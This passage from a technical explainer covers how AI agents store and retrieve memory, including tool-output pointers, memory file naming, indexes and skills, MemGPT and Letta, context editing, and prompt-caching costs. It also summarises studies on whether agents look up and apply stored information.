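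Labate, Azevedo and colleagues at IBM Research applied the idea to tool outputs in *Solving Context Window Overflow in AI Agents* (2025). They put a wrapper around each tool. When the tool produces a large output, the wrapper stores it outside the prompt and returns a path made up of the tool's name and a unique identifier. When the model passes that path to another tool, that tool's wrapper replaces it with the stored data before the tool runs. The tools don't change. A separate tool retrieves the final result for the user.

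In one of their tests, the agent had to find molecules similar to a given one. The first tool turns the molecule into a grid of 128 × 128 × 128 numbers, just over two million in all, and the second tool takes the grid as its input. The ordinary method stopped with an error because the grid exceeded the model's input limit. Labate and colleagues estimate that this method would have used about 20.8 million tokens by that point. The agent completed the task when it used pointers instead, with an average of 1,234 tokens over 50 runs.

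In the second test, which was small enough for both methods, the agent extracted the ingredients from a product's safety data sheet. This took 842 tokens and 11 seconds with pointers, and 6,411 tokens and 43 seconds without them. The paper doesn't report how many answers were correct under each method.

In both tests, the model only had to pass the data from one tool to another. Pointers are less reliable when the model has to read the data itself. Sen and colleagues also ran their comparison with the search results saved to a file, so the model received a path and had to open or search the file. With grep, accuracy fell in nine of the ten combinations and stayed the same in one. The worst case was GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex harness, which dropped from 93.1% to 55.2%. With similarity search, accuracy rose in five combinations and fell in five. Sen and colleagues suggest that some agents struggle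 with the extra steps of finding, opening and using the file, although they did not trace the cause of individual failures.

A pointer also works only as long as the data exists. Labate and colleagues keep stored outputs only while the agent runs, so a path copied into a long-term memory file would no longer work the next day. If an agent may need a result again, the harness has to save it somewhere permanent.

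### Writing entries that the agent can find again

An agent can find what it stored only if the names and wording it chose fit the later question. The model doesn't have that question yet when it writes a note, and summaries written during compaction have the same problem.

*System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how file names and folders affect an agent's searching. Claude Code and Codex answered the same questions using a large collection of documents arranged in four ways, with descriptive or random file names, and in a single folder or in folders nested ten deep. Random names and nested folders each added search steps. With descriptive names in a single folder, the agents averaged 3 to 6 steps per question, depending on the model. With random names in nested folders, they averaged 7 to 16.

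The agents also kept no record of what they had learned about the folders. On average, 42% of the directory listings repeated one the same model and harness had already made in another session. A short index file in the memory store could prevent some of these repeats if the agent keeps it up to date.

A name is useful if the model can connect it to a future request. When customer 4417 writes in, the request comes with her number, so a file named `customer_4417.md` is easy to find. To find a file named `chat_2026-03-14.md`, the model would need to know the date of the damaged delivery, which her question about the kettle doesn't mention.

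How the agent groups its notes also matters, because opening a file puts all of it in the prompt. If the agent keeps both notes about her in one file, a question about returns also brings in her contact preference. If it sorts notes by subject into `returns.md` and `contact.md`, the model will probably open only the first and may then offer to phone her without seeing her contact preference. But sorting by subject helps when a manager asks which customers have extended return periods. The agent has to favour one kind of question or keep links between the files.

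In the memory tool's description, Anthropic tells Claude to keep the directory organised. Developers can add an instruction to update, rename or delete old files and to create new ones only when necessary. For software projects, Anthropic recommends setting up the files in the first session, with a progress log, a checklist of features and a reference to the project's startup script. Claude then reads these files at the start of each later session and updates the log at the end. If a change broke the build on Friday, Claude would find that in the log on Monday without having to guess a file name.

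Other designs give the agent more help with organisation. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the agent writes summaries and groups related information into linked documents. The surrounding software checks each update and produces views by date and by relationship. Every summary links to the original conversation, so the agent can look up details the summary left out.

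In *Librarian Agents*, Singh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to organise files for another model. It reads a collection of documents and writes summary files with links to the originals, which it cannot delete. The training rewards it when the other model answers questions correctly using only the resulting files. On 50 test tasks from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult research questions, this method scored 33 percentage points higher than the best alternative. The tasks involve collected web documents, so the result may not carry over to notes that an agent makes about its own work.

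Good organisation probably matters little while a memory store is small. *Ground Truth First* (2026) cites an earlier study in which accuracy varied by about 20 points between retrieval methods but by only 3 to 8 points between ways of writing memories. In its own tests, how a system wrote its memories also made little difference with about 30 to 60 records per user. With longer histories, selecting records, updating them and keeping track of time became decisive.

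Anthropic also suggests that developers periodically delete memory files the agent hasn't opened for a long time. This keeps the directory short, but it may also delete a useful file that the model left unopened because its name was unclear. If customer 4417's exception were in `misc_3.md`, the clean-up could remove it while it still applied.

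## What does the model see under each arrangement, and what does that cost?

The harness can give the support agent customer 4417's notes in three ways. It can copy them into the prompt, or it can let the model fetch them with the memory tool. The third way is to let the model fetch them and also put an *index*, a list of what it can fetch, in the prompt. In all three cases, the prompt contains the shop's rules, the kettle's delivery date and the customer's question. The table shows what else the model receives on each call and what it does next.

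| Call | Everything in the prompt | Everything behind tools | Index in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both notes. The model answers. | The tool's definition and the instruction to view the directory. The model requests the listing. | The tool's definition and the line "customer_notes.md: return terms, contact preference". The model requests that file. |
| 2 | | The same text and the listing. The model requests `customer_notes.md`. | The same text and both notes. The model answers. |
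| 3 | | The same text and both notes. The model answers. | |

Under every arrangement, the model has both notes by its last call, so it should give the same answer. The arrangements differ in what the model sees on its first call. If it must fetch everything with tools, the first prompt doesn't show that the customer has a history, and the model's only reason to look for one is the general instruction to view the directory. If the prompt includes an index, the words "return terms" show the model that the memory store holds something relevant to a question about returning a kettle.

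### Memories the model doesn't know about

Du uses the term "memory blindness" for when an agent doesn't know that its store contains a critical fact. AI Engineer's *Stateful Agents* (2025), a write-up of a workshop by MemGPT's lead author, Charles Packer, calls this the discovery problem. One person at the workshop saved preferences in the agent's searchable store and then reset the conversation. The agent didn't use them until that person prompted it to remember.

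A developer can require a search at the start of every conversation, as Packer suggested. But the search still needs a query, and sometimes nothing in the user's message points to the right one. *Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 125 pairs of a personal fact and a question whose answer should change because of it. In one pair, a user who has mentioned a tree-nut allergy later asks for a macaron recipe. Macarons contain almond flour, but neither the fact nor the question mentions almonds. Li and colleagues inserted each fact into a long chat history, continued the history for another 38 sessions and then asked the question.

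On indirect questions, GPT-5-mini took the relevant fact into account in 84.0% of its answers when the fact was already in the prompt. Six memory systems that had to retrieve the fact took it into account in at most 14.4%, although they answered between 76% and 100% of direct questions such as "What am I allergic to?" Even the best of the six got the fact into the prompt for only 12% of the indirect questions.

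Most of these systems search automatically, but A-RAG, described in the previous section, lets the model write its own queries. The model had up to 15 steps and could have searched for allergies, but it evidently seldom did, because A-RAG scored 4.8% with one embedding model and 7.2% with another. Keeping a simple profile in the prompt throughout raised the score to 68.8%.

These pairs are deliberately hard. Li and colleagues discarded 700 of their 1,000 candidates because a similarity or keyword search would have found the fact, so the scores do not measure how often retrieval fails in ordinary use. The 84.0% is a best case because that prompt contained the relevant fact and no others. The 68.8% is a better guide to what a developer could expect from keeping memories in the prompt.

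### What an index shows

An index can be as short as a count. In Packer's workshop, the agent's prompt showed that the store held thirteen earlier messages and no archived records. A count shows the model that there is something to search, but not what to search for.

Names give the model more information. Mullick and Tüzün (2026), in *Knowing the Store*, measured how much a model can infer from names and counts before it retrieves anything. They gave the model summaries that list names such as `trip_plan` without the values stored under them, and count the records that are active, replaced, cancelled or expired. The model then estimated whether the store held an outdated record that would make the answer wrong. One question is about what to expect on an upcoming trip to the Brazilian Carnival. The store has three versions for this question: the trip is still on, the user has cancelled it,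 or there is no record of it.

They asked each of 148 questions about three such versions and scored the estimates by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a case with an outdated record above a case without one. Guessing scores 0.5. With summaries that named only the replaced records, five language models scored between 0.76 and 0.85. When the summaries also named the cancelled and expired records, Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 0.76 to 0.88 and Claude Opus 5 from 0.84 to 0.91. A small program that compared the question's embedding with those of the names scored 0.77 with the first kind of summary and 0.88 with the second, so the larger models added little on these short lists.

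The quality of the index mattered a great deal. Mullick and Tüzün also built summaries from the information that one memory system, FR-Bank, records about its contents. With these summaries, Haiku 4.5 fell from 0.82 to 0.71 and GPT-4.1 mini from 0.73 to 0.60. All the stores were synthetic, and the study did not test whether a better estimate leads to a better answer.

An index may also help with the macaron problem, though Li and colleagues did not test one. The model can connect an index line such as "tree-nut allergy" with almond flour before fetching anything, but that connection is harder to make if the line is "health notes".

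### File paths and skills

The simplest index for a folder of notes is a list of paths, because the harness can generate it without a model writing anything. The model then has to choose files by name alone, as it does with the memory tool's listing. A one-line description of each file helps, but someone has to update it when the file changes, or the model will choose files by what they used to contain.

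An index also grows with the store. At 30 tokens a line, ten files take 300 tokens and a thousand files take 30,000. A harness with that many files can list only the folders, which saves tokens but hides the file names again until the model opens a folder. The next section covers a test of this kind of index for software documentation by Vercel, a web hosting company.

A *skill* applies the same idea to instructions. The harness puts the skill's name and a short description in the prompt, and the model fetches the full instructions when a task seems to need them. The shop might have a skill called `damaged-goods`, described as "How to refund or replace items that arrive broken", whose full instructions take 2,000 tokens. If the shop has 40 skills of that length, and each name and description together take 50 tokens, the index takes 2,000 tokens, while the full instructions would take 80,000.

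The model decides whether to open a skill based on its description. If the description of `damaged-goods` were "Delivery procedures", the model might not open the skill when a customer writes that her mug has a crack. Unlike the rules in a rule file, a skill's instructions have no effect until the model fetches them. A rule that applies to every conversation, such as never asking for a card number, therefore belongs in the prompt.

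Developers can treat tool definitions the same way. According to Anthropic's *Manage tool context*, a developer with 50 tools can keep their definitions out of the prompt and give Claude a search tool for finding them. Anthropic suggests this for agents that have ten or more tools and don't need most of them on every turn.

### MemGPT and Letta

MemGPT keeps some memories in the prompt and the rest behind tools, and the model moves information between the two. Packer, Wooders and colleagues (2023), in *MemGPT*, modelled it on an operating system, with the context window as the computer's main memory and outside storage as its disk. The prompt has three parts:

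- The system instructions explain the different kinds of memory and the functions for using them. The model can't edit this part.
- The working context is a block of fixed size for key facts about the user and the agent's own persona. The model edits it by calling functions.
- The message queue contains recent messages and function results, with a summary of older messages at the front.

Outside the prompt, *recall storage* keeps every message automatically, and *archival storage* keeps any other text the model saves. The model has to search both stores to read what they contain. For customer 4417, the note about email might be in the working context, where the model always sees it, and the details of the damaged delivery might be in archival storage.

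When the prompt fills about 70% of the context window, the harness adds a warning so that the model can save what it needs from the queue. At 100%, the harness removes old messages, for example half a window's worth, and combines them with the old summary into a new one. Unlike plain compaction, this loses nothing permanently, because the messages stay in recall storage. But the new summary may leave out the detail that would have prompted the model to search for them.

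Packer and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on questions about earlier conversations. Its accuracy was 35.3% when it received only a summary of those conversations and 93.4% when it could search the full record through MemGPT. The conversations contained roughly 60 messages in total, which would easily have fitted in the model's 128,000-token window. The test therefore shows that searching the full record beats reading a summary, but not whether it beats having the full record in the prompt.

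MemGPT's design continues in Letta, a company and software framework for agents. Letta's *Context Hierarchy* offers four places to keep information:

| Place | In the prompt? | How the model uses it | Recommended limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory blocks | Yes | Reads them directly and edits them with tools | Under 50,000 characters each, fewer than 20 blocks |
| Files | Only the ones it has opened | Opens, closes and searches them | 5 MB each, fewer than 100 files |
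| Archival memory | No | Adds and searches entries with tools | 300 tokens per entry, any number of entries |
| External database | No | Queries it with tools the developer supplies | None |

Memory blocks, which Letta also calls core memory, succeeded MemGPT's working context. Letta recommends them for small amounts of text and for anything the agent must always remember, such as the user's name. An agent that reached every limit would have a million characters of memory blocks, or roughly 250,000 tokens. That is more than some models' entire context window, so the total needs its own limit.

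If the model tries to write more than a block can hold, it gets an error message suggesting summarising the text or moving some of it to archival memory. Several agents can share one block. When one edits it, the others receive the new text the next time the harness builds their prompts.

A model with two kinds of memory has to judge whether the prompt already contains the answer. The Letta Leaderboard tests this by placing the same invented facts first in core memory, where the model should answer directly, and then in archival memory, where it should search. Some models that did well at searching, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, lost points on the core memory test because they searched unnecessarily.

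### How fetched memory can vanish again

A file the model has fetched normally stays in the prompt for the rest of the conversation, but the harness or the provider can remove it. With context editing, Anthropic's servers start clearing tool results once the prompt passes a default threshold of 100,000 tokens, according to Anthropic's *Context editing*. They replace the oldest results with placeholder text and keep the three most recent. The model's tool calls remain unless the developer chooses to clear them too.

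Memory files are often the first tool results to be cleared, because the model usually views its memory directory first and opens files from it next, making these the oldest results in the conversation. Suppose the support agent reads customer 4417's notes, answers her question about the kettle and then spends an hour tracing a lost parcel through dozens of tool calls. When the prompt passes 100,000 tokens, the placeholder replaces the notes. The agent's earlier message with the date of 1 July remains, because it isn't a tool result. But if the agent never mentioned her contact preference, that information is no longer in the prompt.

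The model can use the path in the remaining tool call to fetch the file again, but it must first detect that it needs to. A developer can avoid the problem by listing the memory tool among those whose results Anthropic never clears, but this makes the prompt longer.

When an agent uses both features, Claude receives a warning as the prompt approaches the threshold, so it can save important results to its memory files first. This preserves new findings obtained through other tools, but it doesn't help with the notes about customer 4417, which are already in a file.

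Context editing clears tool results on Anthropic's side just before the prompt reaches the model, so the developer's copy of the conversation stays complete. Anthropic's response includes the number of tool results and tokens cleared. At launch, Anthropic reported that context editing cut token use by 84% in a 100-turn web search test.

### The cost of 20 calls

Suppose a memory store holds 10,000 tokens and a task takes 20 model calls. If the harness puts the whole store in every prompt, the model processes 20 × 10,000 = 200,000 memory tokens.

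With tools, the agent makes three extra calls to request a 300-token listing and two files of 500 tokens each, which brings the total to 23. The first prompt contains no memory. The second contains the listing, the third contains the listing and one file, and the other 20 contain the listing and both files:

$$0 + 300 + 800 + 20 \times 1{,}300 = 27{,}100$$

With a 300-token index, the total is the same but takes 22 calls, because the first prompt already contains the listing. When a task needs no memory, the index uses slightly more tokens. It adds 300 to each of the 20 calls, or 6,000 in total, while a model that must fetch all memory with tools might not look anything up.

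Providers charge less for repeated text through *prompt caching*. They keep a processed copy of the beginning of a prompt and reuse it if the next prompt begins with exactly the same text. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, text read from the cache costs a tenth of the normal input price on most Claude models, and less on the newest ones. IntuitionLabs (2026) reports that OpenAI also charges a tenth for its GPT-5.6 models, as does Google for Gemini 2.5 and later.

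With full injection, 10,000 memory tokens are new and 190,000 are repeats. With tools or an index, 1,300 are new and 25,800 are repeats. The table converts each total into the number of tokens that would cost the same at the full price:

| Price of repeated text | Full injection | Tools or index |
|---|---|---|
| Full price | 200,000 | 27,100 |
| One tenth (most Claude models) | 29,000 | 3,880 |
| One twentieth (Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5) | 19,500 | 2,590 |
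| One fortieth (Claude Fable 5.2) | 14,750 | 1,945 |

Full injection costs about seven and a half times as much in every row, but the gap between the two totals shrinks from 172,900 tokens to 12,805. Anthropic also charges 25% extra when it first writes text to the cache, which raises the Opus 5.5 figures to 22,000 and 2,915. At $4 per million input tokens, the whole task costs about 9 cents with full injection and about 1 cent with tools.

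### What the lookups add

These totals count only the memory, but each lookup also resends the rest of the prompt. If the instructions, tool definitions and question come to 20,000 tokens, three extra calls process another 60,000. Without caching, that brings the total for tools to 87,100, still less than half of the 200,000 for full injection. On Opus 5.5 with caching, the extra 60,000 tokens cost as much as 3,000 full-price tokens, which raises the total for tools from 2,590 to 5,590.

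Each lookup costs more as the rest of the prompt gets longer. Without caching, three lookups cancel the whole saving when the rest of the prompt reaches about 57,600 tokens. At the Opus 5.5 cache price, this happens at about 112,700 tokens. A coding agent that starts looking things up late in a long session can easily have that many tokens in its prompt.

The memory tool also adds tokens of its own. A request to Opus 5.5 with at least one tool carries 286 extra tokens of instructions, and Anthropic's text editor tool, which has similar commands to the memory tool, adds 974 more. If the memory tool adds about the same, each of the 23 calls carries 1,260 extra tokens. The total is 28,980, which is more than the memory itself. With caching, these tokens cost the same as 2,646 full-price input tokens. The model also has to write the three tool requests. At 80 tokens each, they take 240 output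 tokens, which cost the same as another 1,200 input tokens because output is five times the price of input.

On Opus 5.5, tools now use about 9,400 tokens in total, against 19,500 for full injection, so the saving has fallen from 87% to about half. An agent that already has other tools would save slightly more, because its prompt includes the 286 tokens of instructions either way.

The result can be the opposite for a question that needs only one call under full injection. That call processes 10,000 memory tokens. With tools, the agent needs four calls, which process 2,400 memory tokens and resend the other 20,000 tokens three times, for a total of 62,400. Caching narrows this difference, and can reverse it if the rest of the prompt is already cached from another customer's chat.

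The size of the store matters even more. The two notes about customer 4417 come to perhaps 50 tokens, so fetching them uses far more tokens than including them in every prompt. If she has a history of 200 emails, fetching two of them uses far fewer tokens than sending all 200 every time.

The price per token can also jump when a prompt passes a certain length. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 per million input tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens and $0.50 for longer ones, and cached text counts towards the length. If a 10,000-token memory store lengthens a prompt from 95,000 to 105,000 tokens, the uncached price of that call rises from about 1 cent to about 5 cents. Most other current Claude models have a single rate for prompts of any length.

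Tool lookups slow the agent because each one adds a wait for another response, but long prompts are slow too. At the 2025 workshop, Packer estimated that a Claude Sonnet model took about ten seconds with 10,000 input tokens and minutes with nearly 200,000. He didn't specify the output length or any caching, so these figures are only a rough guide.

### Why an edited memory costs more

The cache works only if the beginning of the prompt stays exactly the same. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the prompt starts with tool definitions, followed by the system prompt and then the messages, and a change in one part invalidates the cache for that part and everything after it.

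Suppose the system prompt ends with 10,000 tokens of memory, followed by 60,000 tokens of conversation. The customer says she now prefers the phone, and the agent changes one word in the first line of the memory. On the next request, Anthropic has to process all 70,000 tokens again. Writing them to the cache again costs 35 cents on Opus 5.5, while reading them from the cache would have cost about 1.4 cents. The text before the memory also loses its discount unless the developer has set a separate cache breakpoint where the memory begins.

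The cache also expires. Anthropic keeps it for five minutes after each use, or for an hour if the developer pays twice the input price for the first write. If a customer takes ten minutes to reply, the shop pays full price for the whole conversation again, unless it has paid for the hour.

Harnesses can avoid breaking the cache in several ways, each with a disadvantage. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*, Claude Code does not apply edits to CLAUDE.md during a session, so the agent keeps working from the old text. A harness can instead add the correction at the end of the conversation, which preserves the cache but leaves both the old statement and the new one in the prompt. A third option is to put text that never changes before the memory that changes most, such as the shop's rules before the notes on each customer. Requests about any customer can then reuse the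 cached rules, and an edit to one customer's notes invalidates the cache only from that edit onward.

Tool-based retrieval makes better use of caching than MemGPT's layout. The text of a fetched file arrives at the end of the prompt, so everything before it stays cached. If the agent later edits the file, the cached conversation doesn't change, though it still contains the old version. MemGPT puts the working context before the message queue, so under current caching rules each edit to the working context would make the provider process the whole queue again.

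Automatic retrieval can be expensive for the same reason. If the harness puts the search results in the system prompt, they change with every message, so the conversation after them is never in the cache. Placing the results next to the newest message solves this, as long as the harness leaves them there on later calls. Old search results then accumulate in the prompt.

Context editing also breaks the cache, because it changes text in the middle of the prompt. Suppose Anthropic clears 50,000 tokens of old results from a 100,000-token prompt, and the remaining 50,000 all come after the first cleared result. On Opus 5.5, the next call costs as much as 62,500 full-price tokens, compared with 5,000 if nothing had been cleared. Each call after that saves 2,500, so it takes another 23 calls to recover the extra cost. For this reason, Anthropic lets developers set a minimum amount to clear. Because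 cached text is so cheap, making room in the context window is a better reason to clear old results than saving money.

### Length and position

A longer prompt can also make the answer worse. *Lost in the Middle* (2023), the best-known evidence for this, found that models used information best when it was at the beginning or end of a prompt and worst when it was in the middle. Packer and colleagues cited that paper as a reason to keep MemGPT's prompt small. *Lost in the Middle* tested models that are now several generations old, so its figures should not be applied to current ones.

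Newer evidence suggests that length still matters, though more for some models than others. The lists in Mullick and Tüzün's study averaged 2.6 names. When they padded the lists to 60 names, the score of the program that compares embeddings dropped from 0.92 to 0.74 on replaced records. Scores for GPT-4.1 mini, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 5 fell with it, while those for GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol fell by only 0.06 to 0.07. Sixty names are still a tiny prompt by current standards, so this measures how well a model picks one relevant name out of many similar ones. A model has to do the same with an index, which gives developers a reason to keep indexes short even when tokens are cheap.

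Anthropic's 2025 test, in which context editing alone improved performance, is consistent with this. But without context editing, at least in the 100-turn search test, some agents would have run out of room in the context window and received no credit for the unfinished task. The gain may come as much from letting those agents finish as from the model using a shorter prompt better.

With caching, the cheapest place for a stable memory is near the beginning of the prompt, where Anthropic recommends putting anything that stays the same between calls. But in a long conversation, a note placed there is tens of thousands of tokens away from the customer's latest message, even though it should change the answer. A fetched file enters at the end of the prompt, right before the model continues, but it moves further back with every later call. Developers can measure the effect of position on their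 own agent by moving the same note to different places in a long prompt and comparing the answers.

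## Does the agent look up what it needs and use what it is given?

A memory can be correct, current and stored in the right place, and the agent can still act as if it didn't exist. This can happen in three ways, shown here with the two notes about customer 4417:

| What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't look | It applies the standard 30 days without opening her notes |
| The agent looks and gets the wrong text | It finds customer 4471's note and offers her 90 days |
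| The agent has the right text and doesn't apply it | It reads that she prefers email and offers to phone her |

When the harness places memory in the prompt, the agent can't fail to look it up. But the harness may still pick the wrong notes, and the model may not apply the right ones.

Suppose an agent searches its memory in 90% of the cases where it should, finds the right text in 90% of those, and applies it in 90% of those. It then uses the memory in 0.9³, or about 73%, of cases. If the harness supplies the text instead, and chooses the right text 90% of the time, the figure rises to 0.9², or 81%, so most of the loss remains.

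### Vercel's test of skills and an index

Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* describes a test from January 2026 in which agents often didn't look. Vercel develops Next.js, a framework for building websites. Version 16 contains functions too new for the models to have learned in training, and the tasks required agents to write code with them. Vercel compared four arrangements:

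- no documentation
- a skill containing the documentation
- the same skill, with an added instruction in AGENTS.md to explore the project and then open the skill
- an index of the documentation in AGENTS.md, with the documents themselves in a project folder

| Arrangement | Passed overall | Build | Lint | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 53% | 84% | 95% | 63% |
| Skill | 53% | 84% | 89% | 58% |
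| Skill with instruction | 79% | 95% | 100% | 84% |
| Index in AGENTS.md | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

"Build" means that the code compiled, "lint" that it passed an automatic check for common errors, and "test" that it behaved correctly.

With the plain skill, the agent did not open the documentation in 56% of cases. The added instruction raised the rate of opening it to at least 95%, but the results depended on the wording. When Vercel told the agent that it must invoke the skill, the agent read the documentation first and paid too little attention to the project. In one task, it wrote the web page correctly but left out a required change to the configuration file. When told to explore the project first, the agent made both changes.

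The winning setup combined in-context memory with tool-based retrieval. The 8KB index contained only folder and file names, so the agent still had to open a file by its path to learn how a function worked. Vercel attributes the result partly to the agent never having to decide whether to look something up. That is true of the index, but the agent still had to decide whether to open the documents it listed. On every call, though, the agent could see from the index that the documentation existed and which subjects it covered.

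The index also came with an instruction telling the agent to rely on the documentation over what it had learned in training. Vercel didn't test the index without that instruction, or the skill with it, so the test can't separate the effect of the index from the effect of the instruction.

### Was opening the skill enough?

If opening the skill were all that mattered, the plain skill should have helped a little. With the instruction, the agent opened the skill in about 95% of cases and gained 26 points over no documentation. With the plain skill, it opened the documentation in 44% of cases, which should have given a score of about

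$$53 + 0.44 \times \frac{26}{0.95} \approx 65$$

The actual score was 53%. The agent may have opened the skill mainly on tasks it would have passed anyway, or the instruction to explore the project may have helped by itself.

The gap may also be due to chance. Vercel doesn't give the number of tasks, but every percentage in the table matches a whole number out of 19, and no smaller total fits them all. If there were 19 tasks, as these rounded figures suggest, the difference between 65% and 53% is about two tasks. The plain skill's test score, which Vercel suggests may be lower because of distraction, is lower by a single task. The 56% doesn't match any whole number out of 19, so Vercel probably counted it over repeated runs or on an earlier set of tasks, which makes the calculation even rougher.

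By the same inference, the agent passed nine tasks with the index that it failed without documentation, and failed none that it passed without documentation. Nine coin tosses all land the same way only once in 256 tries, so this difference is unlikely to be luck. The agent also passed four more tasks with the index than with the skill and an instruction. Four tosses all land the same way once in eight tries, so luck could more easily explain that difference.

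### How often other agents open their skills

How often agents open the skills they are given depends heavily on the model. In *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026), agents looked for security flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, and could choose from 83 skills. GPT-5.5 opened skills in all 40 audits, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro opened none in the same harness with the same skills. No combination of model and harness used more than 27 of the 83. Vercel doesn't name the model it tested, so its 56% figure may not hold for a current one.

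An agent can also plan a lookup and then not make it. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026) describes a run in which the model GLM-5 had to program an adaptive cruise control. Its plan named three skills to load before starting: one on control loops, one on vehicle motion and one on performance measures. It loaded only the one on control loops and failed the task. In another run, MiniMax M2.5 planned a data visualisation without mentioning any skill, although the library contained one for that purpose.

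The same paper found that agents select skills more reliably when selection is their only job, even with the full list in view. It attributes this to the model having to keep checking each skill description, like a standing instruction, while it works on a task. A harness could therefore make a separate call that only picks the skills, and load them before the task begins. That would prevent the model from forgetting to look, but it would require an extra call, and the model might pick wrongly before the details of the task are clear.

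Skipping a lookup doesn't always make the answer worse. The paper *mimeo* (2026) tested skills compiled from the public work of well-known AI researchers. Agents opened them in 5 of 16 runs, and never opened the one about Richard Sutton, whose research agenda doesn't look relevant to a code review. The 16 runs averaged 0.979 on the paper's coverage score, compared with 0.957 when the same text was always in the prompt. Agents didn't read the text in 11 of those runs, so they evidently didn't need it for these tasks.

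An agent that opens a skill may still fail to follow it correctly. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026), a separate paper with a similar title, found that agents misapplied or ignored a skill's guidance in 10.0% of the cases where they had skills.

### Context files that add little

Vercel chose tasks that needed information the model didn't have. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested ordinary programming tasks and found much less benefit. They gave four coding agents 300 tasks from popular Python projects and 138 from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written their own context files, such as AGENTS.md.

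Files written by a model lowered the success rate by 0.5 points and raised the cost by 20% on the popular projects. On the others, they lowered the success rate by 2 points and raised the cost by 23%. Files written by developers raised the success rate by 2.4 points and the cost by up to 19%. None of these changes in success rate was statistically significant.

The agents read and followed the files. When a file mentioned `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests and opened more files, which explains the higher cost. But overviews of the project didn't help them reach the relevant files sooner. A coding agent can list and search the folders itself, so an overview mostly repeats what it would find anyway. Vercel's index, by contrast, led to documents that the agent otherwise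 lacked.

Gloaguen and colleagues also saw one model, GPT-5.1 Mini, run commands to find the context file and then read it, sometimes several times, even though the text was already in its prompt. Placing memory in the prompt is supposed to make these steps unnecessary.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, compared three arrangements: no context, the whole AGENTS.md in every prompt, and a set of wiki files that the agent could open. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs with no context and 55.6% with either AGENTS.md or the wiki. Codex passed 58.8% with no context, 56.9% with AGENTS.md and 52.9% with the wiki. Khatri then examined runs that had narrowly failed. In one, the agent was supposed to renew a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that tried again after a failure. Nothing in the project's context file would have corrected that design choice.

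With 17 tasks, the study could easily have missed a real effect. In Khatri's simulation, it would have detected even a 30-point difference only 57% of the time. One result suggests that such files can save time. The context file for the opshin project warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.67 times per run without the warning, 2.44 times with it in the prompt and 1.67 times with it in a wiki file. It finished about a quarter sooner with the warning in either place. This result rests on four or five tasks, and Khatri treats it as exploratory.

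### When the text is wrong

An agent that opens the right document can still fail if the document contains a mistake. *We Ran 250 AI Agent Evals*, from the website-building company Wix, compared documentation with skills on Wix tasks. Agents fetched the text themselves in both cases, so the comparison is about the quality of the text rather than whether agents looked it up.

When extending a Wix app, agents completed 85% of tasks with improved documentation and 78% with skills. When calling Wix's web interfaces, they completed 80% with either. Improving the documentation had a larger effect than the choice between the two formats. Small corrections, such as adding a missing installation step or fixing an inconsistent field name, raised completion on the app tasks from 67% to 87%.

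Several skills contained errors that slowed the agents down. One included instructions to build a component with a library that the project wasn't set up for, so the agent built it, hit the mismatch and started again, using 94% more tokens than with the documentation. Another had a code sample with a missing line, which increased token use by 39%. Accurate skills saved 30% to 50% of the tokens. Wix also found that agents with a skill followed it closely and were less likely to look for a simpler solution.

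The completion rates are weaker evidence than the token counts because Wix asked the agent to judge its own work after each run. The samples are also small. If Wix divided its 250 runs evenly between two kinds of task and three conditions, each percentage comes from about 42 runs, and the gap between 85% and 78% is about three runs.

### Needless and repeated lookups

An agent told to search more often may also search for things it has already been given. The Letta Leaderboard detects both needless and missed searches by pairing tests of core memory, where the facts are in the prompt, with tests of archival memory, where the agent has to search for them. A model would lose points for searching in the first kind of test or for not searching in the second.

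Letta invented all the facts, so a model can't answer from its training. One question is which filmmaker featured a man named John Buckler in a documentary about coral bleaching. GPT-4.1 grades the answers, and unnecessary memory operations lower the score. In a separate test of writing to memory, a simulated user tells the agent some facts, Letta deletes the conversation, and the agent has to answer from whatever it saved. In another test, of updating memory, the user contradicts a stored fact.

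Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 scored consistently well on both kinds of memory, so a model can learn when to search and when not to. But a question that names John Buckler supplies an obvious search term. The test doesn't cover questions like the one about macarons, where nothing in the wording points to the stored fact.

*MEMTRACK* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested memory tools in a more realistic setting. Its 47 scenarios simulate work at a software company, with information spread over chat messages, work tickets and code. The agent answered about three questions per scenario with no memory component, with Mem0, or with Zep. Mem0 and Zep gave it extra tools for storing and searching notes.

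| Model | No memory component | Mem0 | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.1% | 61.0% | 60.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.4% | 11.8% | 14.0% |

None of the differences between columns was significant. Deshpande and colleagues observed that the models generally went back to the original source instead of using the memory tools. In one run, GPT-5 fetched the same ticket on its 8th and 25th tool calls. About a fifth of all tool calls repeated information the agent already had. The paper describes a clear increase in repetition with memory tools, but for GPT-5 the share rose only from 20.6% to 21.4%.

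Agents had little need for a memory store in these scenarios. The messages and tickets averaged about 4,000 tokens and never exceeded about 11,000, and the agent could fetch any of them again with a single call. So the test mostly measures whether agents adopt a memory tool when they have an easy alternative. An agent that starts a new session without access to the old messages doesn't have that alternative.

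### Finding the wrong text

*Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) tests every combination of three ways of storing conversations and three ways of searching them, to separate bad searches from bad use of the results. Each of the nine combinations was run on 1,540 questions from LoCoMo. The harness did the searching and put the five best results in the prompt, so GPT-5-mini, which answered the questions, could not skip the lookup.

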